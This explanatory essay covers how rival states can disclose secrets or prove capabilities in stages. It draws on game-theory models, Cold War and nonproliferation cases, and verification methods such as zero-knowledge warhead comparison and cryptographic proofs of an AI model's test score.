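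B may doubt that any government is incorruptible. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020) allows for this doubt by assuming that every type of player would gain from betraying someone who trusts it, and that types differ only in how strongly they are tempted. In the paper's main example, a seller can give buyers good or poor service. The seller's role could be filled by A, making a claim that B must decide whether to believe, or by B, receiving a secret that it might exploit.

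A seller earns 1 by betraying a buyer's trust and 1 − θ by honouring it, so θ measures the temptation to betray. Suppose θ is 0.2 for some sellers and 0.6 for others, and a buyer gains as much from good service as he loses from betrayal. If buyers knew a seller's type, a patient seller could average at most 0.8 when θ is 0.2 and 0.4 when θ is 0.6. If buyers don't know the type, the more tempted seller can average up to about 0.62, according to Pei's results, because buyers may mistake it for the less tempted one.

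The seller can earn this extra income only by sometimes betraying buyers, and each betrayal makes them more suspicious. In the equilibria Pei constructs, the seller can rebuild its reputation after exploiting it, so it may alternate between good and bad behaviour for a long time. Eventually, buyers stop learning about the seller's type, and it can no longer profit from their uncertainty.

A reputation can therefore be valuable even when everyone knows that the other side is tempted. The benefit is smaller when betrayal does more damage. If a buyer would lose nine times as much from betrayal as he would gain from good service, he must be at least 90% confident before trusting the seller. The more tempted seller could then average only about 0.45, compared with 0.40 if buyers knew its type. Rival states could be in a similar position if one false claim or stolen capability might make them lose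 a war.

### Trusting a recipient with a secret

*A model of gradual information disclosure* (Xu, 2021) studies restraint by the person who receives the information. A financial expert knows about some investment opportunities but can't make full use of them alone. An investor could help her, but he may be disloyal and take the information for himself. No contract protects her, so she has to decide how much to disclose, when, and how much to use on her own.

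Suppose her information is worth 100 to her if the investor cooperates, 40 if she uses it alone, and nothing if he steals it. A disloyal investor earns half the value of any information he receives by cooperating, and the full value by stealing. Delaying by one period reduces everyone's payoff by 10%. (These figures are invented, and the example allows only two disclosures.)

The expert could disclose 64 now and offer the remaining 36 in the next period if the investor cooperates. A disloyal investor would gain an extra 32 by stealing the first part but lose the chance to steal the second, which is worth 32.4 to him after the delay. So he cooperates at first and steals only the second part. If the expert thinks the investor has a 50% chance of being loyal, her expected payoff is about 80, compared with 50 if she discloses everything at once.

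| Chance that the investor is loyal | Use it alone | Disclose everything at once | Disclose in two parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 10 | 29 |
| 30% | 40 | 30 | 61 |
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| 80% | 40 | 80 | 90 |
| 98% | 40 | 98 | 96 |

The best policy follows the pattern in *A model of gradual information disclosure*. The expert uses the information herself if she has little trust in the investor, and discloses it all if she trusts him almost completely. In between, she discloses it gradually.

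When the investor has a 30% chance of being loyal, the two-part plan is harder to carry out because the expert would rather use the last 36 herself than risk losing it. A disloyal investor expects this, so he is more tempted to steal the first part. In the example, he does so a little over a third of the time. If the investor cooperates, the expert raises her estimate that he is loyal to 40%, which is just enough to make her willing to continue. Her expected payoff would rise from 61 to about 74 if she could commit to disclosing the second part whenever he cooperated on the first.

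Xu finds that commitment can help in the full model too. Under the best schedule an expert can commit to, a disloyal investor cooperates until the last period, when he takes his reward. Even a commitment to a deadline can help when the expert's trust is moderate, because a disloyal investor is then less likely to betray her before the deadline.

The expert needs to see whether the investor has stolen the first part before she discloses the second. In the 50% example, if she detected a theft only half the time, she could safely disclose only about 47 in the first period. If she detected one theft in five, she could safely disclose only about 26. If she could never detect theft, a disloyal investor would steal both parts, and she would earn slightly less by disclosing in stages than by disclosing everything at once.

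This is a serious problem for state A because B, unlike the journalists, could secretly use what it learned. A might then mistake B's silence for restraint and reveal more.

Xu's expert can also reward restraint with the rest of her information. A wants to withhold the core of its secret, so it would need to offer something else that B wanted to keep receiving.

The honesty condition also applies to restraint. Let h be B's gain from exploiting one disclosure and w the value to B of each later period's disclosure. If A would detect any betrayal and stop cooperating, B should hold back as long as h is no greater than δw/(1−δ). With δ = 0.9 and a 20% chance each period that the contest ends, the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so each future disclosure would have to be worth at least 39% of B's gain from one betrayal.

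B might value future disclosures this much if A used them to warn B about flaws that threatened both countries, or to reassure B that A was complying with a treaty. B would probably value them much less if A was using them to deter it or force a concession. B could still want the information, but it might not mind if A's demonstrations stopped. A's reputation for honesty wouldn't change this, and might even make stealing information from the disclosures more useful, because B would know they were genuine.

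### Starting with small stakes

Partners who are unsure of each other often start by risking little. The economist Joel Watson modelled this in papers published in 1999 and 2002, in which neither partner is certain of the other's intentions. As Xu describes the result, their relationship generally starts small and grows over time. Watson's partners choose only whether to cooperate or betray, because the size of each contribution is fixed in advance, whereas Xu's expert can decide how much to disclose as she goes along.

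*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) finds a similar pattern in a model of advice. An adviser knows the facts needed for a series of decisions. The recipient may share the adviser's goals or have a hidden bias. The adviser tells the truth as long as the recipient makes the decisions the adviser wants. A biased recipient may therefore act against its own wishes at first to get accurate advice later.

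For this to work when the bias is large, later decisions have to matter more than earlier ones. In the model, suppose a biased recipient wants every decision to differ from the adviser's preferred one by as much as the two possible right answers differ from each other. Each decision must then be four times as important as the one before. Over five periods, the first accounts for 0.3% of the total stakes and the last for 75%. With three-quarters of that bias, each decision must be 2.25 times as important as the one before, and the last accounts for 57%.

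Starting small protects the adviser in the early periods, but most of the danger remains at the last decision, when a biased recipient has no reason to hold back. Restraint on small matters alone doesn't show that a recipient is unbiased, because a biased recipient that expected larger opportunities later would also behave well.

A and B could still use small disclosures to learn about each other. If B exploited something minor, A could stop before revealing anything important. But B's good behaviour should reassure A less if B knows that something much more valuable is coming.

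Atakan and colleagues also assume that the facts behind each decision are independent, so advice about one doesn't help with the next. But pieces of an AI training method may fit together. If B kept them all and exploited them only at the end, A would lose its early disclosures as well as the last one.

### How screenwriters and start-ups protect their ideas

Businesses face a less severe version of this problem. In Hollywood, a screenwriter can pitch an idea early or write a complete script before trying to sell it. A 2014 study by the economist Hong Luo found that buyers were reluctant to meet unproven writers about early ideas, so these writers had to develop their ideas fully or abandon them. Experienced writers could attract buyers at any stage, and tended to sell their weaker ideas early and their better ones later.

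The reputation a writer earns from past work makes a buyer willing to listen before there is a finished script, but it doesn't guarantee that the buyer will behave well. Similarly, a state with a history of accurate claims might persuade a rival with less evidence, but it would be no safer from theft.

Start-ups have to worry more when the investor is a large corporation, which may have cash and factories they need but may also be able to copy their technology. Riitta Katila, Jeff Rosenberger and Kathleen Eisenhardt found in 2008 that start-ups were more willing to take this risk when they needed those resources and could defend themselves through secrecy or timing. For example, a start-up might wait until its technology was harder to copy before approaching a corporation.

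Secrecy and timing limit what a partner can take, so they work even if the partner has no reputation for restraint. A could use both by keeping a capability secret until it had a larger lead or a replacement for that capability.

In a 2014 paper, Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger examined how well-connected venture capital investors help protect start-ups from corporate partners. Such an investor can warn other companies about a corporation that steals ideas, or keep it out of future deals. The prospect of this can deter a corporation from stealing even if it never expects to work with the same start-up again.

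The protection depends on the investor learning about the theft and having something the corporation wants. Both conditions are harder to meet between states. Allies might impose sanctions on B for exploiting A's disclosure, but A would have to convince them that B had done so. B could claim to have developed the capability independently, and A might have to reveal more of its own method to prove otherwise. Some allies might also depend on B for trade or hope to obtain the technology themselves.

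Repeated dealings are also a less reliable protection between rival states. A corporation that steals one start-up's idea will probably need other start-ups later, but if B could use A's secret to gain a lasting military advantage, it might no longer need A's cooperation or care much about its reputation with anyone else. B's restraint over minor disclosures would then be a poor reason for A to reveal the core of its capability.

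## What happened when rival states disclosed in steps

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and had publicly committed to international control of atomic energy. Five consultants to the State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, worked out how such control could operate. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's bomb materials and the plants that made them. The authority would need American knowledge to do its work, so the consultants had to consider the order in which the United States would hand that knowledge over.

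### Releasing atomic secrets in stages

The consultants tied each disclosure to the point at which someone would need it.

| When | What the United States would disclose | What it could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The United Nations debates the plan | Theory and general descriptions, mostly about peaceful uses | Almost all practical know-how |
| The authority starts work on raw materials | Everything relevant to finding and controlling them | Reactor and weapons technology |
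| The authority plans reactors and power plants | Reactor technology, early enough for planning and research | Weapons technology |
| The authority takes up weapons research | Weapons technology | Nothing |

Dean Acheson's committee, whose covering letter appears in the official *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), also expected at least four stages.

To make the first stage credible, the consultants wanted UN delegates to know enough to "recognize that no relevant or significant matters have been withheld". They compared what the delegates would need with a list that seven Manhattan Project scientists had drawn up in December 1945. Much of the information on the list was already public, and the scientists favoured releasing the rest eventually, even without a system of international control.

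The consultants judged leakage by how much time it would save a rival. Theory would help a rival rule out unworkable methods, settle parts of the design early and work on several steps at once. They thought this might save a year or so, or no significant time, and said they could not estimate it reliably without knowing how far the rival had already got. They expected the American monopoly to fade over the next five to twenty years in any case. If the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have its factories, its stockpiles and people with experience of making bombs.

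The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which set out a plan for international control of atomic energy, left the exact order of many steps to negotiators, on the grounds that the order would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether it worked. The negotiations then failed partly over that order. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, after adding penalties that no great power could veto. Under his version, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted every country to ban and destroy atomic weapons first. The Soviet Union also objected to intrusive inspections and to losing its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it couldn't take effect without Soviet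 consent.

The early disclosures might have leaked less than Americans feared. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had already passed details of the bomb's design from Los Alamos to Soviet intelligence, and after Hiroshima everyone knew a bomb was feasible. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after the consultants finished their report.

### Osgood's small steps

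Baruch and Gromyko each wanted an agreed timetable before giving anything up. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side begin without one. He called this strategy graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking it, but large enough for the rival to take seriously. The country should announce each step in advance, explain that it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite a response. It should keep taking steps for a considerable time even if the rival doesn't respond.

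President Kennedy, who knew Osgood's work, tried something similar on 10 June 1963. He announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and would not resume unless another country did. According to The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance* (2014), the Soviet government printed the whole speech in newspapers with a combined 10 million readers and stopped jamming the Voice of America's recording of it. Khrushchev then matched the initiative. Within two months the two governments agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

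Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests revealed nothing about how American bombs worked, and the Soviet Union could check it by monitoring the atmosphere. But it's hard to tell how much the halt achieved, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides eight months earlier, and Kennedy announced in the same speech that they had already agreed to new test-ban talks in Moscow.

In *Just GRIT and Bear It*, Bidgood finds the same approach in President George H. W. Bush's conduct. In September 1991 Bush announced large withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied in October with similar cuts. They acted within weeks, whereas a treaty might have taken years. But neither side could inspect the other's withdrawals, and American officials later questioned whether Russia had kept all its promises.

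UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that states often act alone when a problem can't wait for negotiations, or when they distrust each other too much to act together. These steps can still prompt a response or help lead to a formal agreement, though the effect may be delayed and indirect.

### How large the first step should be

If a gesture requires almost no sacrifice, an aggressor could make it too. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, a trustworthy state would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it, while an untrustworthy state prefers the reverse. Neither state knows which kind its rival is. A trustworthy state can show that it is trustworthy by taking a risk that an untrustworthy one would refuse.

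A simplified version with invented payoffs shows how large that risk needs to be. Two states each gain 1 if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. A state that cooperates alone loses 1, while its rival gains 2 if untrustworthy but only 0.5 if trustworthy. If they interact only once, a trustworthy state will cooperate only if it is at least 67% sure that the other is trustworthy too.

Suppose the two states divide the issue into two rounds, and a trustworthy state continues only if the other cooperated in the first. An untrustworthy state might then cooperate in the first round to exploit its rival in the second. The first round has to be large enough to make this strategy unattractive.

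| Each state's trust in the other | Smallest first round that exposes an untrustworthy state | Largest first round a trustworthy state would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 40% of the total stakes | 40% |
| 40% | 44% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 60% | 55% | 86% |

In this example, staging halves the trust they need, from 67% to 33%, but the first step still has to put at least 40% of the stakes at risk. Kydd's theory fits the end of the Cold War, when Gorbachev made concessions that a Soviet leader planning to attack would have been foolish to make. In December 1988, for instance, he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops without waiting for a deal.

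The psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory evidence on Osgood's strategy in 1978, much of it from games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. The evidence broadly supported the strategy, including Osgood's advice to announce a conciliatory move and then carry it out as promised. But the players had very little at risk compared with a state's security.

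Four economists later tested the gradual part of the idea on its own, in laboratories at two Chinese universities. In each of twelve periods, the members of a group decided whether to contribute a set amount or nothing. They earned a return only if everyone contributed, and otherwise the contributors lost their money. The economists randomly assigned people to three versions, which differed in the first six periods and had the same high stake in the last six.

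| Stakes in the first six periods | Groups in which everyone contributed in the final period |
|---|---|
| High throughout | 16.7% |
| Low throughout, followed by a jump | 33.3% |
| Rising a little each period | 61.1% |

Raising the stakes slowly helped much more than starting low. A small success gave people reason to expect that the others would contribute at the next, slightly higher stake, but a sudden jump seems to have weakened that expectation. When the economists reshuffled everyone into new groups, people from the gradual version were 12.2 percentage points more likely to contribute at first, but they became less willing once their new partners let them down.

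The experiment is a good model for rivals who would both like to cooperate but doubt each other, because nobody in it could gain by betraying the group. Starting small works less well when players can gain by betrayal. In a 2006 experiment on a prisoner's dilemma played twice, the economists James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson found that putting the larger stake in the second round worked best, but cooperation in high-stakes second rounds was low. None of these experiments included leakage, since a player who contributed didn't teach the others how to do without him.

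### Testing bombs while the rival watched

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons, but they still hadn't ratified the treaty in 1988. The Reagan administration suspected that the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit. To measure explosions, the United States wanted to run a cable into the ground near the bomb and calculate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviet Union preferred seismic readings, which didn't require foreigners at its test site.

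They settled this with the Joint Verification Experiment, which proceeded in steps:

- In January 1988, experts from each country toured the other's test site.
- On 17 August, the United States exploded a bomb in Nevada while Soviet scientists took their own measurements.
- On 14 September, the Soviet Union exploded one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, while Americans did the same.

The two tests let each side compare the methods on explosions it had measured at close range. Seismologists could also use the Semipalatinsk result to interpret their records of earlier Soviet tests. In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty took effect that December.

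Each country inevitably learned something about how the other drilled its shafts and ran its site. A cable close to a bomb might also pick up clues to its design, so the 1990 rules allowed the host to block the sensitive part of the signal. As far as the public record shows, neither country learned how to build a better weapon. They were trying to prove the size of an explosion, which they could measure without opening the bomb.

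### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil had nuclear programmes without full international inspection in the early 1980s, and each worried the other might build a bomb. After both countries returned to civilian rule, presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney met in November 1985 and set up a joint group on nuclear policy. In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, where Argentina had secretly built a plant to enrich uranium.

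Sarney reciprocated in September by telling Alfonsín that Brazil had learned to enrich uranium, before announcing it to the public. In April 1988 he invited Alfonsín to the enrichment plant at Aramar, and that November he visited Argentina's reprocessing laboratory at Ezeiza. The two governments agreed in 1990 to keep common accounts of their nuclear material. In July 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. Both countries accepted full international inspection in an agreement signed that December.

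The visits showed that each president was willing to let the other see his most sensitive plants, but they couldn't rule out hidden sites elsewhere. Brazil's military had dug a deep shaft at Cachimbo that looked suited to a nuclear test, and Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, publicly closed it only in September 1990. Regular inspections later provided the evidence about hidden sites that the visits couldn't.

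Argentina and Brazil each learned that the other's enrichment worked, but this did little harm because both already had the technology. Walking through a plant also reveals much less than its drawings would. Brazil still protected the details. In 2004 it kept international inspectors from fully seeing its centrifuges at Resende, so they had to account for the uranium in other ways. The rivalry had also been easing since 1979, when the two countries settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river, which made this a favourable case for disclosing in small steps.

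### Iraq's declarations

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq's first declarations left out most of the nuclear programme and denied that it had any biological weapons. That summer it also destroyed many undeclared weapons in secret, so it later couldn't prove what it had destroyed. The Security Council then demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure".

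Iraq submitted a series of declarations, each presented as final, and revised them as inspectors found gaps. In July 1995 it admitted to having made biological agents but denied putting them in weapons. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the following month, and Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents. Each correction made the record more accurate but also showed that the previous "final" version had been false.

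In December 2002, Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages stating that it had no weapons of mass destruction left. This was true, but Iraq had made similar statements when they were false, so the declaration provided almost no evidence that the weapons were gone.

Finding no weapons didn't help Iraq much either. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that American intelligence agencies expected to find little direct evidence because Iraq had been so good at hiding things. Suppose an analyst was 80% sure that Iraq had hidden weapons, and thought an inspection would find them one time in five if they existed. A clean inspection would lower her confidence only to 76%, and it would take ten independent ones to lower it to 30%. A single inspection thorough enough to find them nine times in ten would have about the same effect as those ten.

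But Iraq had reason to fear thorough inspections even when it had no weapons. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting against him. The most contested sites included his palaces, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him personally. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials were largely unaware of how much this fear mattered, and they took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

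### A leak on paper

North Korea's disclosures in 2008 leaked something it presumably had not meant to reveal. In May it gave American diplomats about 18,000 pages of operating records from its Yongbyon nuclear complex to support its account of how much plutonium it had made. According to press reports that June, American analysts found traces of highly enriched uranium on the pages. At the time, North Korea was denying that it had a uranium enrichment programme.

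The traces weren't conclusive, since they could have come from imported equipment, but in November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of new centrifuges at Yongbyon. A state that discloses something physical can't know everything a rival's laboratory will find in it, even if officials have read every page and approved its release.

### When inspection exposes too much

Coe and Vaynman use the Iraqi case to support a general theory of why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. They argue that states refuse to give inspectors unlimited access because inspectors checking for cheating would also see things that could help the other side in a war or an arms race. Such access would remove the fear that the other side will cheat, which is the usual explanation for why these agreements are rare.

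In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other wants assurance that it won't. Let A be the state under inspection and B the state that inspects. (Coe and Vaynman label them the other way round.) A complies if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k,

where τ is the chance that B detects cheating in a given period, λ is the chance that A's secret effort succeeds in that period, k is the cost of the effort, and G is what success would be worth to A. S is the value that the deal saves by preventing a conflict, which is the most A can lose if B catches it. As before, δ is the weight on payoffs one period away.

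As an invented example, suppose the dispute is worth 20. A conflict now would leave B with 13 and A with 5 and destroy the other 2. If A managed to arm first, it would get 15 from a conflict. Each attempt to arm uses up 0.1 and has a 10% chance of success, and δ is 0.95. If inspections revealed only whether A was cheating, B would need a 39% chance of detecting it in each period.

The deal must also be safe for A. If inspections reveal too much, B will do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. With these figures, that happens once A's exposure raises B's payoff from a conflict by more than 1.1. Suppose B's spies and satellites alone would detect cheating 10% of the time, and each further 10 percentage points of detection requires inspections that shift some of the conflict payoff from A to B.

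| Payoff shifted to B per 10 points of detection | Detection B needs | Total payoff shifted | Can they make a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 0 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 42% | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 44% | 1.0 | Barely |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.0 | No |

B needs more detection as A becomes more exposed, because a weaker A has more to gain from arming. In the last row, any inspection good enough to reassure B is too revealing for A. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

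*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the problem of controlling technology that has both civilian and military uses, as almost all technology does to some degree. Its historical cases fit its theory quite well. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count, but they made no similar agreement on aircraft or armies. A factory that built airliners could soon build bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain refused to admit inspectors because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain feared that if France found out, it would stop relying on Britain's promise of protection.

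In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Later in the decade, negotiators agreed on a narrower system, including a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that inspections threatened to embarrass their military more than to weaken it. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

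Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of global arming over the past two centuries, but their trade-off may not have caused all of it. They infer leaders' motives from historical records, and governments may have had several reasons for rejecting inspections. A government that wanted to keep arming could have used security as an excuse. The evidence is strongest where the reasoning was private, as in Saddam's recordings and the British Cabinet papers.

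### Do small steps avoid the trade-off?

Suppose A and B are in the position shown in the last row of the table, and A discloses gradually. After two steps of 10 points each, B has a 30% chance of detecting cheating, and A has shifted 1.0 of the conflict payoff to B, just below the safe limit of 1.1. A third step would bring the total shift to 1.5, which is over the limit. It would also raise B's chance of detection to only 40%, and B needs 47% to be reassured. A therefore has to stop after two steps, more exposed than before and still without a deal.

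Small steps only postpone the problem if the final arrangement would be unsafe. They may also make it worse, because A may have been safer before it took the first one. Inspections also expose A for longer than a demonstration does, because A must remain open to them for as long as the agreement lasts. What B learned last year may go out of date, but new visits keep updating it.

Small steps can help if they show that the final arrangement is safer than it looked. The Joint Verification Experiment let both sides test a measurement they had argued about, on one explosion each, before they wrote it into a treaty. Such a trial is worthwhile when A doesn't know how much an inspection will leak. It would have helped Saddam less, because he already knew that some inspections helped his enemies.

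Early steps may also change what the two sides expect of each other. If A becomes confident that B has no wish to attack, A can safely reveal more. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves this out because each side already knows the other's payoffs. Argentina and Brazil may be an example, though their change of government came before the visits and probably explains much of the visits' success. Vaynman develops a related idea in a 2026 book. According to the New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement*, domestic upheaval such as a new leader or social unrest can create uncertainty that makes arms control possible between adversaries.

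Coe and Vaynman suggest three other circumstances that would ease the trade-off. A trusted third party could inspect A and tell B only whether A was complying. Better satellites or other sensors could let B check for itself. And open societies have less to lose from inspections, because outsiders already know more about them. All of these reduce how much information leaks for a given amount of proof, whereas dividing an inspection into smaller visits usually doesn't.

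### Proving restraint and proving strength

Most of the successful disclosures so far were about compliance or intentions. When a state proves compliance, it is usually showing that it hasn't built or tested something, so the rival has no weapon to copy and whatever leaks is incidental, such as the layout of a base. When a state proves its intentions, as Kennedy did, the evidence comes from what it gives up, and it may not have to reveal any technology.

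Proving a capability is harder because the evidence may be what the rival wants. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses weapons that stop working once an enemy understands them. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret so that the Soviet Union wouldn't make them quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret anyway, the Soviet Union responded as feared, and the United States needed years to recover some of its lost tracking ability.

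Green and Long expect states to reveal a capability when it isn't unique and the adversary is unlikely to respond effectively. Two American decisions from the 1980s illustrate this. According to East German intelligence sources, a programme called CANOPY WING could interfere with Soviet military command systems. The United States didn't reveal it because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways of listening, and changing codes and procedures would have been expensive for the Soviet air defence forces.

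Green and Long apply their theory to long peacetime rivalries, in which the political benefit of revealing a capability may justify giving up some advantage in a war. Their main evidence is a detailed history of American antisubmarine warfare, so it's less certain how well the theory describes other countries or technologies. In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), they debate the danger that revealed technology will spread.

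State A's model for finding flaws in power-grid software partly resembles both American examples. B could quickly repair any flaw that A showed it, so each flaw, like CANOPY WING, is best kept secret. But if the model can keep finding new flaws, B's repairs don't remove A's capability. A could then reveal a few flaws as proof without losing much, as long as B couldn't use them to build a similar model.

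A state may also be able to show what a weapon does without showing how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests revealing just enough about an anti-ship missile to convince rivals that it can hit a ship at a certain distance, while hiding the technical data. The United States seems to have done something like this with stealth aircraft. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth was real but fed them misleading details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft.

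Rivals may doubt even an honest state that uses this approach, because they know that demonstrations can mislead. Holmes recalls that Cold War Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennas on deck and looked formidable, while better American ships kept their missiles out of sight. A state may even plan a series of demonstrations to mislead. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, describes cumulative disclosures designed to confuse a rival and make it spend money. If B suspects A of doing this, it will give each new demonstration less weight.

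The history therefore gives only limited support to the idea that A could prove a capability in small steps. The stealth case comes closest, but it relied on deception, and nobody outside the Soviet government can be sure how much the American disclosures influenced it. There is better evidence that rivals can verify restraint when they design the evidence carefully and already have some wish to cooperate.

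### After New START

For about a decade, the United States and Russia routinely disclosed information about their nuclear forces to each other. The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each side gave the other detailed data on its forces twice a year, sent notifications when those forces changed, and accepted up to 18 inspections a year. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections. These disclosures concerned compliance, and neither side had to explain how its warheads worked.

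The exchange ended well before the treaty did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. But that May it published its totals, 1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and urged Russia to return to full compliance. Russia didn't publish comparable figures.

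In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. His offer did not restore inspections or the exchange of data. The two governments had not formally agreed to it when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which also ended their legal duty to resume exchanging data. They notify each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement that doesn't depend on New START.

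Better verification technology wouldn't be enough to restart the exchange. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be seriously open to a deal, and finds that they don't appear to be. Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't check how many warheads are inside a missile, as New START's inspectors could.

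## Techniques that reveal less at each step

Blocking part of a signal, as the 1990 rules for nuclear tests allowed, is a simple way to reveal less. Physicists and cryptographers have since developed more thorough ways for one side to check a claim while seeing little else. These methods all require trust in something, such as a reference warhead, a chip or a foreign evaluator.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

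In a 2014 article on nuclear inspections, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston used marbles to explain how a zero-knowledge proof can establish a claim without revealing why it is true. Suppose A has two cups and wants to convince B that they hold the same number of marbles, without revealing how many. A secretly puts marbles in two buckets so that each needs one more cupful to reach 100. B decides which cup goes into which bucket, A pours, and B counts the marbles in both buckets to check that each holds 100.

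If A is honest, B finds 100 marbles in each bucket however B pairs the cups with the buckets, so B learns nothing else about the cups. If the cups hold 30 and 40, A can prepare buckets of 70 and 60, but half the time B will choose the pairing that reveals the mismatch. After five rounds with new buckets, a dishonest A has a 3% chance of going undetected.

The nuclear version replaces the cups with two warheads. One is a reference that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because B's inspectors picked it at random from a deployed missile. A claims that the other is the same type. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead to a bank of detectors, and the number that reach each detector depends on the warhead's design. A secretly preloads the detectors with counts that should bring them all to the same total, and B chooses which bank goes behind which warhead. If the warheads match, B sees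 the same total on every detector, apart from random noise. If A has substituted a fake, some totals differ, and A risks revealing part of the design through those differences.

This method proves that an object matches something B already accepts. A would find it harder to prove a new AI capability this way, because B has no reference model to compare with A's.

An information barrier needs no reference warhead. A detector measures the warhead in full, a computer in a sealed box compares the result with criteria both sides have agreed on, and the inspectors see only a green or a red light. Britain and Norway built one together in a project that began in 2007. But the box does record the secret, so A has to worry about a hidden memory or transmitter, and B about whether A has rigged it to show green. They could build several identical boxes and let B pick one at random to dismantle, while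 the inspectors use another.

A single light can reveal a lot if B can keep changing the question. Suppose the box shows whether a warhead contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. If B could choose a new threshold for each measurement, ten answers would narrow the mass to about a thousandth of the original range. A should therefore agree on the questions with B before the first measurement.

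### Proving a model's score

A can make similar proofs about an AI model. A first publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without revealing them. B then sends test questions. A returns the answers with a proof that the committed model produced them, and B marks the answers and checks the proof on its own computer. B learns the answers and the score, but if the proof is zero-knowledge, the weights stay hidden. Neither side has to trust the other's hardware, but both have to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it.

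A commits to the model before seeing the questions, so it can't then train the model on them. The proof also makes it much harder for a bluffer to use thirty human specialists, since text written by a person wouldn't match the model's computation. B would still have to check the prompt, where the specialists could hide their advice. B, rather than A, would also have to run the program under attack, because a proof about the model doesn't show that messages from outside software are genuine.

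Until recently, such proofs were practical only for small models. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues worked with models about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The 2024 system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to measurements in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a faster prover for a model with 32 billion parameters. One graphics processor takes 92.5 seconds to prove a text of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), which is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and each proof costs 6.4 cents. At that rate, a test of 1,000 questions of this length would take one processor 26 hours and cost $64.

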